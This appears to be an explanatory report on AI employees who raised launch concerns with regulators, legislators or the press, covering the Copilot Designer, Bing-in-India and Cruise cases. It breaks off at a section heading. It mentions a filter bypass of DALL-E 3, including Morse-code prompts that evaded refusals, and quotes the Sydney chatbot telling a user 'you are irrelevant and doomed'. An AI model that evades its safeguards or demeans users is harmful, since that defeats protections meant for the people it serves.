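# AI employees who took concerns about product launches to regulators or the press

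## How can a concern about an AI launch leave the company?

AI companies test a new product or model before releasing it, and employees sometimes disagree with the release decision. Most of these disagreements presumably stay inside the company, but in a few cases an employee has taken the objection to a regulator, a legislator, a court or a journalist. The known cases range from a letter about driverless taxis in 2022 to lawsuits and resignations in 2026, and include cases at Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta.

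A launch is any release to users outside the developer, including a preview or a limited public test. An internal channel is any way to raise a concern within the company, from talking to a manager to writing to the board. An external disclosure is any communication of the concern, or of internal information, to someone outside the company. A whistleblower is an insider who believes there is wrongdoing or danger and reports it to someone who might act on it. This includes people who only use internal channels.

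### How a company decides to launch

The large developers publish their rules for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did so first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests models for severe risks and decides whether to release them. Staff first run automated tests on each frontier model to see whether it may have crossed a threshold in one of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can ask for slower work, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model fail or produce harmful output. If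 the model has crossed the threshold that OpenAI calls "High", staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether these reduce the risk enough. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone they choose, then makes the decision.

OpenAI states that the advisory group has no power to "filibuster" that decision and that the leadership may decide without it. The leadership also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. Even if a tester convinces every member, the group can only make a recommendation. One person makes the decision, which the board of directors can reverse. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also demand reports.

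Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create. The reports come out every three to six months rather than with each new model, but a significantly more capable model requires its own analysis.

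These frameworks leave out most of what can go wrong with a product. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The harm from an image generator that draws violent scenes, or a chatbot that invents facts, would ordinarily fall far below both thresholds.

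Such products go through ordinary launch review, the checks and sign-offs a product must pass before release. Microsoft described its version in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The team developing a product generally red-teams it, and reviewers consider the results when assessing whether it is ready. An AI Red Team independent of the product teams tests whatever Microsoft has designated as high-risk. Teams must also notify the Office of Responsible AI of "sensitive uses", meaning those that could affect people's safety, rights or life opportunities.

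Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. The company's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The periods and units do not match exactly, but there were far fewer operations than reviews, so most reviews probably rely on testing by the people who built the product. An employee elsewhere in the company who finds a fault is then contradicting the team that wants to ship the product.

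Review can change plans quickly when the results reach people with the authority to act. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a few days of tests on an upcoming model, Astra, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and the company itself announced the finding.

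### Where an employee can object on the way

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists gaps in red-teaming and launch processes among the concerns staff should raise. The company prefers that they do so in normal discussions with colleagues who know the product. If that fails or feels unsafe, they can go to the Compliance department or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance can pass a concern to senior management, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

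The next step depends on how Compliance classifies the report. For misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of safety policy, OpenAI assigns an investigator, aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no comparable timetable for it.

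The distinction is defensible, because competent people disagree about risk and a compliance officer is badly placed to decide again whether a model is safe. But the hotline can do little for an employee who has already told the decision-makers everything and lost the argument, since the right people had the information and made the decision. That employee also has the most reason to take the concern outside the company. OpenAI asks staff in this position to remember that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong.

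Even so, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI, which campaigns for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously and gives them a choice of recipients. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director, and the board receives quarterly updates on all such reports. The channel is for breaches of the policy, and a worrying product may not breach it. Microsoft also has an anonymous channel.

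Access to internal test results and risk reports lets employees check what decision-makers knew before accusing them of ignoring it. OpenAI staff may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees.

A letter to the board of directors bypasses management but stays inside the company. Unlike a safety team, directors can overrule a chief executive. But they depend on management for much of what they know about a product, and the complaint is usually about management. If the employee publishes the letter, it becomes an external disclosure, with the same risks as any other.

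### The routes out

The main external routes differ in their consequences for the employee and in what the recipient can do. In the table, "retaliation" means dismissal, demotion or other punishment for raising a concern.

| Route | What the employee risks | What evidence the recipient gets | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or attorney general | Retaliation, if the employer learns or guesses who complained | A complaint, often with documents, usually in confidence | Demand records, investigate, sue the company |
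| Legislator | The same, and the office may make the material public | A letter, a briefing or documents | Question the company publicly, seek hearings, propose laws |
| Court | Legal costs, long delays, a public dispute with the employer | Sworn statements, and records the company must hand over | Award damages or issue orders, within the limits of the claim |
| Named statement to the press | Job, future employment, a claim for breach of confidentiality | A first-hand account that reporters can question and check | Publish, and ask the company for comment |
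| Anonymous leak to the press | Dismissal or a lawsuit, if the company identifies the source | Messages or documents, often with little context | Publish, though readers cannot judge the source |

Legal protection is generally stronger for reports to government than for disclosures to journalists. OpenAI likewise allows staff to report to federal agencies, Congress or the California attorney general without telling the company first, but its policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. For staff in the European Union, OpenAI notes that the law may protect a public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time or when the danger to the public is imminent.

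Journalists can't compel a company to answer, but they can publish before a product is released, and investigations and lawsuits rarely produce results that early. Publication can also draw in people who can compel answers. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal gives the example of Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, who told the press how the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Wylie risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements, and a series of federal inquiries followed.

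People often use more than one route. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that by July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. They also gave Senator Chuck Grassley's office a letter about the complaint. The Washington Post reported on the letter first, and Grassley's office then shared a copy with the Associated Press.

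The following month two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for information about reports that the company had kept workers from voicing concerns. Such a letter takes a legislator little effort and puts the question on the public record, but it does not oblige the company to change a product.

OpenAI's 2026 framework lists employee escalation, regulators and the press among the sources from which the company may learn of a safety incident. A leak may therefore alert senior management to a problem that a lower-level manager had set aside.

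### Why launches produce disclosures

Marketing staff, business partners and customers plan around a launch date, so a tester who finds a fault two weeks beforehand has little time to be heard, and any further test could delay the launch. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep pace, with periodic deeper studies to validate them. That is a sensible way to handle many releases, but it leaves less time to debate unexpected findings.

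A competitor's actions can also weaken an objection that an employee bases on the company's own rules. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) highlighted a clause under which the company might release a model with "critical" risk if another laboratory had already released a similar one. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's model exists and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that loosening its own would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival and announce the change, so the public should at least learn of it.

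Problems are easier to fix before release, when the company can still delay, add a filter or restrict who gets access. Afterwards, customers depend on the product and some of the harm may already have happened. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies. An employee who has given up on internal channels therefore has good reason to go to a regulator or the press before the launch. Several employees went only after it, when the released product's behaviour had given them better evidence.

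### One launch, or AI in general

Some insiders go public with a warning that concerns no particular product. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any equity there vested. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He feared that racing would lead to it. No launch review could have settled his complaint, because he wanted a slowdown across companies. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI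 employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), he welcomed a call for such a slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made days after the resignation.

An objection to one launch is narrower and easier to check, because there is a product, a decision and usually a record of who knew what. Six questions make such cases comparable:

- What did the employee find? Outsiders can reproduce a harmful output, but they can seldom verify that testing was too short.
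- Whom did the employee tell inside the company, and how long before the release?
- Who could have stopped the launch, and did the concern reach that person?
- What did the company answer? A reasoned refusal differs from silence, even if the product ships on the same day.
- How did the matter get out, and did the employee choose that route or did someone else pass the material on?
- What changed afterwards? Companies alter products for many reasons, so a fix that follows a disclosure may have been on its way already.

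## Why did a Microsoft engineer write to the FTC and the board about Copilot Designer?

Copilot Designer is a Microsoft tool that turns written prompts into pictures. It had Microsoft's own filters but used DALL-E 3, a model that OpenAI had released in October 2023. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months trying to persuade Microsoft or OpenAI to take it out of public use. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. He said he wrote because he had failed to convince management, which had refused to withdraw the product and had not warned users.

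Jones's letter to the board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), included copies of his earlier letters and a post he had made inside the company. These documents make the case unusually easy to follow week by week, though mostly from his side.

The product belonged to another team, and Jones seems to have had no part in its launch review. Nover's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* describes him as a red-teamer whose job was to test this technology, but Jones called the work personal research.

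### What Jones found

To prevent harmful images, a developer can remove explicit pictures from the training data, refuse a prompt before it reaches the model, and check the finished image and withhold it. OpenAI told GeekWire in January 2024 that it did all three. It said it had filtered the most explicit material out of the training data, and that ChatGPT declined requests that named a public figure and checked every image before the user saw it.

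Microsoft and OpenAI used different safeguards with DALL-E 3, so the same prompt could give different results in their products. As O'Brien reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024), Jones said the "core issue" was in DALL-E 3 but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer. He based this claim on his own use of the two products. If he was right, fixing those problems needed no new research, because OpenAI, Microsoft's supplier, already had filters that worked better.

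Jones's complaint had two parts, and the companies' replies make sense only if the two are kept separate. In early December 2023, he found a way to bypass some of DALL-E 3's guardrails and produce violent and disturbing images. This is a common kind of security report, in which someone deliberately bypasses a filter and the developer fixes the flaw.

Over the next two months he also collected harmful pictures that required no trick to produce. His main example was the prompt "car accident". Copilot Designer's output included a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car, and several women in lingerie sitting on the hood or walking past. A prompt filter cannot prevent this because the words are harmless. The model added the sexual content, and Microsoft's final check on finished pictures did not block it. A child doing schoolwork may get such a picture without knowing it was possible.

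OpenAI knew of the tendency before the release. It wrote in the DALL-E 3 system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, that harmless prompts could occasionally produce suggestive images, especially of women. Jones quoted the passage in three of his documents as proof that both companies had known. It is good evidence that OpenAI had, and Microsoft could read the card like anyone else. But the passage describes "DALL·E-early", apparently a version from before the release, so it can't show how often the finished product produced such images.

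The evidence about the finished product consists of Jones's archive of more than 200 pictures and similar images generated by CNBC, the broadcaster that first reported his March letters. It shows that the fault existed but not how common it was, because Jones never gave a rate. He wrote only that the tool had a tendency to add such a woman to "some of the pictures".

The archive also mixed very different kinds of images. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* describes what the tool drew for "pro-choice", including demons about to eat an infant. Nover mentions Disney-branded handguns, beer cans and vape pens, which are mainly a legal matter for Disney. Jones conceded that the tool was fairly good at catching gun violence and blood, but it would keep drawing teenagers with realistic assault rifles. People will disagree about whether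 some of these images are dangerous or only tasteless. The sexualized women in the "car accident" pictures are harder to defend, since no user had asked for them.

### December 2023: a closed case and a deleted letter

Jones reported the bypass to his managers on 1 December. They told him to also enter it in Report It Now, Microsoft's system for security incidents. He received a reply the same day and later shared it with GeekWire. The responder wrote that the team monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cyber threats, that the report did not seem to affect either, and that Jones should try OpenAI's website. The responder then closed the case.

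A team that watches for intruders cannot fix an image model, so the answer is reasonable by itself. But the responder closed the report without sending it to anyone responsible for the product that contained the model, which Microsoft was offering to the public.

On 9 December Jones submitted the details through OpenAI's website and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter to OpenAI's directors on LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns. He urged them to suspend DALL-E 3 in OpenAI's own products and in the service that other companies build on, and to review the whole process from the training data onwards. He argued that adding filters to a dangerous model after training was not enough. (Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* puts this letter in January, but Jones's own documents consistently give 14 December.)

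Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, so Jones promptly told his managers about the post. His manager soon told him that the legal department demanded he delete it immediately and that an explanation would follow by email. Jones deleted it. He wrote that the explanation never came, although he asked repeatedly over the following month and offered to help fix the fault.

The legal department may have had a legitimate concern, because Jones had announced an unrepaired weakness in a partner's product. He had not described the technique, but the news that one existed could have prompted people to look for it. Jones suspected a commercial motive. Microsoft had an interest in keeping DALL-E 3 available, while OpenAI's charter gave its non-profit board a primary duty to humanity. In March he still did not know whether Microsoft had passed his letter to OpenAI's directors or had simply wanted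 to avoid bad press.

Microsoft could easily have answered that suspicion by delivering the letter privately and telling Jones it had done so. It later said that a senior product leader had shared his feedback with OpenAI. Feedback between product teams is useful for fixing a bug, but Jones had written to OpenAI's board, which could overrule the company's management.

### January and February 2024: lawmakers and an internal post

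In late January the news site 404 Media traced explicit fake images of Taylor Swift to a Telegram group that used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. Microsoft said the origin of the images was unclear but strengthened its filters. Jones saw this as the kind of abuse he had warned about.

On 30 January he wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Washington's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He asked them to look into the risks of image generators and how the companies governed them. He also proposed a government system for reporting and tracking AI risks, which employees could use without fear of retaliation.

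The companies now responded through the press. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. OpenAI said the same of its own systems and added that it had investigated as soon as it received the report. Microsoft also said it had recommended that Jones use its "robust internal reporting channels" before going public. Jones replied by quoting the message that had closed his case on 1 December, and said that by five o'clock that afternoon nobody at Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns.

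Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the bypass. Jones wrote on 14 December that it had still worked that morning. The companies may have tested it after a repair, or they may have meant that it got past one filter but another caught the result. Jones's letters do not describe the technique, so readers cannot try it. Both companies may well have investigated promptly, as they said, but Jones had no way of knowing that, and silence after a report looks much like neglect. The denials also covered only the bypass, not the pictures that came from harmless prompts, where the user had no filter to defeat.

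In February Jones met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. He also kept raising his concerns inside Microsoft. On 14 February he posted in a company forum for reaching senior leaders, urging Microsoft to remove Copilot Designer until it fixed the problems. By his count the post drew more than 70,000 views. He sent pictures to the Office of Responsible AI and met senior managers in charge of Copilot Designer.

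In that meeting, he wrote, a senior leader told him that reports to the Office of Responsible AI about their products did not reach the product team. The office took reports through an email address that forwarded to five employees. Senders received no tracking number or promised response date, and as far as Jones knew, no system tracked reports through to resolution. He compared this with Microsoft's handling of cyberattacks, where reporting, response and training were well established. The comparison is fair and explains much of what happened to him. The established cybersecurity channel treated his report as outside its scope, and the Office of Responsible AI, which did cover such reports, seems to have had few procedures for handling them.

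Microsoft pointed to its internal channels and Jones said he had used them, and both statements were accurate. He had gone to his managers, the security system, the responsible AI office, an internal forum and the product's leadership, but none of these channels gave him a decision with reasons that he could have accepted or appealed.

### The letters of 6 March

Jones asked the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee for three independent inquiries. The first would examine whether Microsoft's legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete his letter. The second would investigate management's decision to keep marketing AI products without disclosing known risks, and the third would review how the company handled reports of AI incidents.

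Microsoft had recently run a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot with the line "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device.", and the Android app was rated "E for Everyone". In his letter to Khan, Jones argued that the company was promoting the tool as safe for children of any age while it knew of faults that it did not prominently disclose. This part of his complaint was the closest to the FTC's usual work, because it concerned the difference between what a company told its customers and what it knew.

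In his letter to the FTC, Jones asked the agency to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers, and hoped it would work with companies on clearer disclosure. He did not request an investigation, a fine or an order to withdraw the product, although *Shane Jones*, a case study by the whistleblowing campaign group AIWI, describes him as urging the FTC to investigate.

| What Jones asked for | Whom he asked | Known response |
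|---|---|---|
| Suspend DALL-E 3 and review it from the training data onwards | OpenAI's board, 14 December 2023 | None from the directors; OpenAI staff later met him |
| Examine the risks and the companies' practices; create a safe reporting system | Three members of Congress and Washington's attorney general, 30 January 2024 | A meeting with Senate committee staff in February |
| Withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards | Microsoft management, repeatedly | Refusal; the product stayed available |
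| Add warnings and change the Android rating to "Mature 17+" | Microsoft management | No change by 6 March |
| Educate the public about the risks | FTC, 6 March 2024 | Confirmation of receipt, no comment |
| Hold two investigations and a review of incident reporting | Microsoft board committee, 6 March 2024 | No public response |

By 8 March, two days later, Copilot Designer had started blocking the terms "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). It also blocked requests for images of teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. In a statement quoted by Neowin, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was continuously monitoring and adding controls to strengthen its filters.

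Publicity most likely prompted Microsoft to add the new blocks after Jones's internal reports had failed to. The blocks closely matched his examples and came two days after CNBC published them. Jones had been reporting faults for three months, and had described the rifle pictures in his internal post three weeks earlier. However, Microsoft did not credit him, and it had already tightened its filters once after the Taylor Swift images.

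Blocking prompts was also a shallow fix. Banning "pro choice" stops that phrase from producing demons, but it also blocks every harmless poster someone might request with those words. It doesn't fix whatever caused the model to draw demons, which may surface under another phrase. The approach fails completely for "car accident", which no company could sensibly ban, and The Decoder noted that violent car-crash scenes were still getting through after the changes. A better check on finished images would have addressed more of Jones's examples than a longer list of banned words.

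Jones pointed to Google's response a few weeks earlier, when its Gemini chatbot produced historically false images of people. Google suspended the feature, and its chief executive addressed the problem in a memo to staff. A large developer could evidently switch off an image tool when it wanted to. But Google acted after public outrage, and Jones had only an internal archive until CNBC covered the story.

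No public action by the FTC or Microsoft's board has come to light since. The FTC did pursue a broad investigation of Microsoft that Khan had opened, but Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* describes an antitrust case about matters such as software licensing, and nothing links it to Jones's letter. A board committee may have investigated privately, but if so, its findings have not become public.

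Jones kept his job, according to AIWI. OpenAI eventually met him to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for a separate discovery, that prompts in Morse code could get DALL-E 3 to produce images it would have refused in English. Jones told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if he needed it. The law may not have covered him, since much of what he reported was probably legal.

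### Between the supplier and the seller

Microsoft first sent Jones to OpenAI, which owned the model and was the only company that could retrain it. But Microsoft controlled most of what would have protected Copilot Designer's users, including the filters, age rating, warnings and advertising, and it could take the product down at any time. OpenAI could truthfully say that its own safeguards worked, but that would not help people using Microsoft's product.

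The referral also shaped what Jones asked for. His public letter in December asked OpenAI, the supplier, to take the drastic step of suspending the whole model. Only after Microsoft had refused to withdraw the product did he ask for a warning and a different age rating, which Microsoft could have provided by itself. If someone at Microsoft had accepted his first report as a complaint about a Microsoft product, the discussion might have started with these modest requests.

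A company that sells a product built on someone else's model can close this gap without much expense. It needs one person responsible for every report about the product, including reports about the parts it bought. That person forwards the problems only the supplier can fix and tells the employee who reported them how the supplier responded. Microsoft did some of this when one of its leaders contacted OpenAI, but Jones apparently learned of that from a press statement.

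### A Bing test in India

In June 2024, three months after Jones's letters, a former employee of OpenAI, Microsoft's supplier, told the press that Microsoft had made an early OpenAI model available to the public before the companies had reviewed it.

Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in reply to a UK government request about its safety policies. The two companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or before "downstream deployment", which covers a partner's use of the model in its own product. Microsoft wrote that the process began in 2021 and that the companies had applied it to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

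Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4 (Roose, 2024). Kokotajlo told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

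On 23 November 2022, a user in India had already posted strange replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post three months later, when the new Bing was unsettling users elsewhere. It could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled the new Bing's. The post also does not show which model produced them, so it is weak evidence for Kokotajlo's claim. But it suggests that Microsoft had a warning from its own test before it offered the chatbot more widely.

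Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied the account. He told the Times that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

The denial hurt Kokotajlo's credibility for a while. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. It noted that the India test was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. He was vulnerable to the denial because he was passing on what colleagues had told him and had no document to show.

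After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed itself. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found a small "flight", a trial on a limited group of users, that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

That confirms the central allegation, that the public used the model before the board had considered it. Shaw did not say in the statement what the board knew about Bing's behaviour when it gave its approval, or whether it considered stopping the wider release. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the company's safety record in general terms and mentioned its anonymous hotline, but her statements in the article did not address India.

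Unless Shaw, Microsoft's spokesman, was deliberately misleading the paper in his first denial, he did not know which model had run in a public test some 18 months earlier and needed further research to find out. A review board that kept a register of every deployment could have told him in minutes. His mention of a "predecessor" is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 date in Microsoft's letter to the UK government. Perhaps the process existed in 2022 but the board did not yet have its later form, so a product team could more easily have overlooked it.

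If a team can avoid review by calling a launch a small test, the board will see only the launches that teams choose to bring to it. Approval afterwards completes the paperwork, but by then the board can no longer protect the people in the test, and refusing means telling a partner to pull something that is already running. Microsoft could argue that small trials are how a company finds faults before they reach everyone, and that a full review of each one would slow useful testing. That argument has some force when a trial changes the colour of a button, but this trial introduced a model that few people outside OpenAI had used, and its users could receive the model's answers just like customers after a full release.

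Kokotajlo raised less specific concerns internally than Jones did. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more effort into guarding against risks. By his account, Altman agreed but little changed. Roose does not report that Kokotajlo ever complained about the India test itself, so the case is less useful for judging how OpenAI responds to a concern about one launch than for showing how long a lapse can stay hidden. About a year and a half passed between the test and Microsoft's confirmation. Kokotajlo could speak about it partly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, at the risk of losing equity he valued at about $1.7 million.

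According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, published in May 2026, the India deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023. The public did not yet know of the episode.

The same lawsuit produced sworn evidence about another attempt to bypass the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati now runs a rival laboratory, and Musk, who brought the case, owns another, but she was speaking under oath about a conversation she had taken part in.

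AI Directory adds that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure that the model went through the board. The review took place because Murati doubted what Altman had told her and was senior enough to ask the lawyer directly, which would have been much harder for an engineer two or three levels below her.

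## What can a regulator do with a warning about one product?

The FTC confirmed that it had received Shane Jones's letter about Copilot Designer and did not comment further. A regulator can act on such a letter only if it has a legal power that covers the complaint, and the FTC has no power to approve AI products before release. Some other agencies approve products in advance, including the two that license driverless taxis in California. Since June 2026 the US government has also controlled the release of some of the most capable AI models, although Congress has passed no law for that purpose.

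### The FTC and products already in use

The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, which roughly means that it matters to the consumer's decision (FTC, 2025). A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh.

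A claim that an image generator is safe for children could meet the FTC's test for deception. A parent who saw the Android app's "E for Everyone" rating could reasonably conclude that a child who typed an innocent prompt would not get sexualized pictures. If the tool produced them often enough, the rating was misleading, and it was material if parents relied on it. In a case against Colgate-Palmolive, quoted in *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, the Supreme Court held that misrepresenting any fact is deception if it materially induces someone to buy. The FTC's definition does not require proof that the company meant to mislead.

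Microsoft could have replied that its slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." sounds more like a claim about availability than a promise about safety, and that an occasional bad picture does not necessarily make a rating false. Unlike Jones, the FTC could have found out how often such pictures appeared, perhaps from Microsoft's own test results and user complaints. In consumer protection cases, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to produce documents, give testimony and answer written questions.

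An unfairness claim fits better than a deception claim when a company has promised little, though the FTC uses unfairness less often. Someone who types "car accident" into an image generator cannot reasonably avoid a picture they had no reason to expect, but proving that the picture caused substantial injury would be harder.

The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study without accusing any of breaking the law, as it did in its inquiry into companion chatbots. If it suspects a violation, it can bring a case before an administrative law judge and eventually order the company to stop. The company may settle at the start, or appeal to the full commission and then to a federal court. A first order under the general ban normally carries no fine, but breaking that order does. Facebook's $5 billion penalty, which the Congressional Research Service cites as an example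 of the FTC's reach, came after the company had violated an earlier order.

The FTC can act against deception mainly after a product's release, because a company usually has to tell consumers something before it can deceive them. A warning before launch can still be useful, since the FTC may ask a court to stop a company that is "about to violate" the law. Companies must notify the agency of large mergers and wait before completing them, but they have no similar general duty for new products. The FTC would therefore need someone to tell it about the launch, the fault and what the company planned to tell customers. An employee with access to both the test results and the draft advertising could do that.

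Complainants often hear nothing back because the FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential. The agency may confirm one if the company has already disclosed it, or if the commission decides that disclosure would serve the public interest. Confidentiality protects companies from suspicion over complaints that come to nothing, but it also leaves whistleblowers unable to tell whether the agency is investigating or has discarded their letter. Jones could therefore infer little from the FTC's initial silence. More than two years have since passed without a public case, which makes it more likely that his letter did not lead to one.

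### The Cruise letter

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed two state permits to charge passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judged whether the cars could drive safely, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulated the passenger service. On 19 May 2022, two weeks before it voted on Cruise's first permit for paid driverless rides, the commission received a letter in its whistleblower inbox from someone who claimed to work at Cruise.

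Automotive News' *Cruise accused of ‘chaotic’ safety culture by alleged whistleblower* (2022) gives the fullest account of the letter. The writer said that Cruise cars regularly became stranded in traffic, alone or in groups, and that staff sometimes could not move them remotely and had to wait for a tow. The writer had also documented a safety concern that went unaddressed for six months, and said Cruise hid information about crashes from employees working on critical safety systems. The writer said employees generally did not believe the service was ready but were afraid to admit it because of what leadership and investors expected.

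The commission approved the permit on 2 June. After the Wall Street Journal reported the letter in July, a spokesperson said the agency was looking into it, but did not say whether the commissioners had known of it when they voted. The letter's writer had offered to help verify their identity. The agency did not say whether it had accepted, and the Journal could not confirm that the writer worked at Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* (2022) describes a 30 June Reddit post that was worded similarly to the letter and whose author said the commission had not replied.

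Cruise answered that several government agencies tracked and published its safety record. It also cited an internal April survey of more than 2,000 employees, in which 94 percent of respondents agreed that safety was a top priority at the company. That is evidence against the view that Cruise was careless. But Cruise had not asked employees whether the cars were ready, and people who are afraid to voice doubts at work may also be guarded in a company survey.

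Under its test for a permit, the commission could take little account of what the writer knew. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), staff assessed whether the application was complete and whether Cruise had a reasonable plan for protecting passengers. They had stopped accepting outside responses to the application in December 2021, although San Francisco's transport agencies submitted comments on the draft decision on the day the letter arrived. The commission limited the permit to 30 cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour and not in bad weather.

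In August 2023 the commission removed most of these limits. Cruise could now charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, with no limit on fleet size. San Francisco had objected, citing 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars that people had reported through emergency calls between late May and December 2022. The large majority involved Cruise. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) called such incidents concerning but dismissed the city's reports as "anecdotes". The commission had a stronger case against the city's crash statistics, which covered only about 790,000 miles and included several collisions in which someone else had rear-ended the Cruise car.

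Better statistics might not have changed the outcome, because the commission had set no threshold for past performance and left the cars' technical safety to the DMV. It did not mention the employee's letter in its 2023 decision.

### The crash and the suspension

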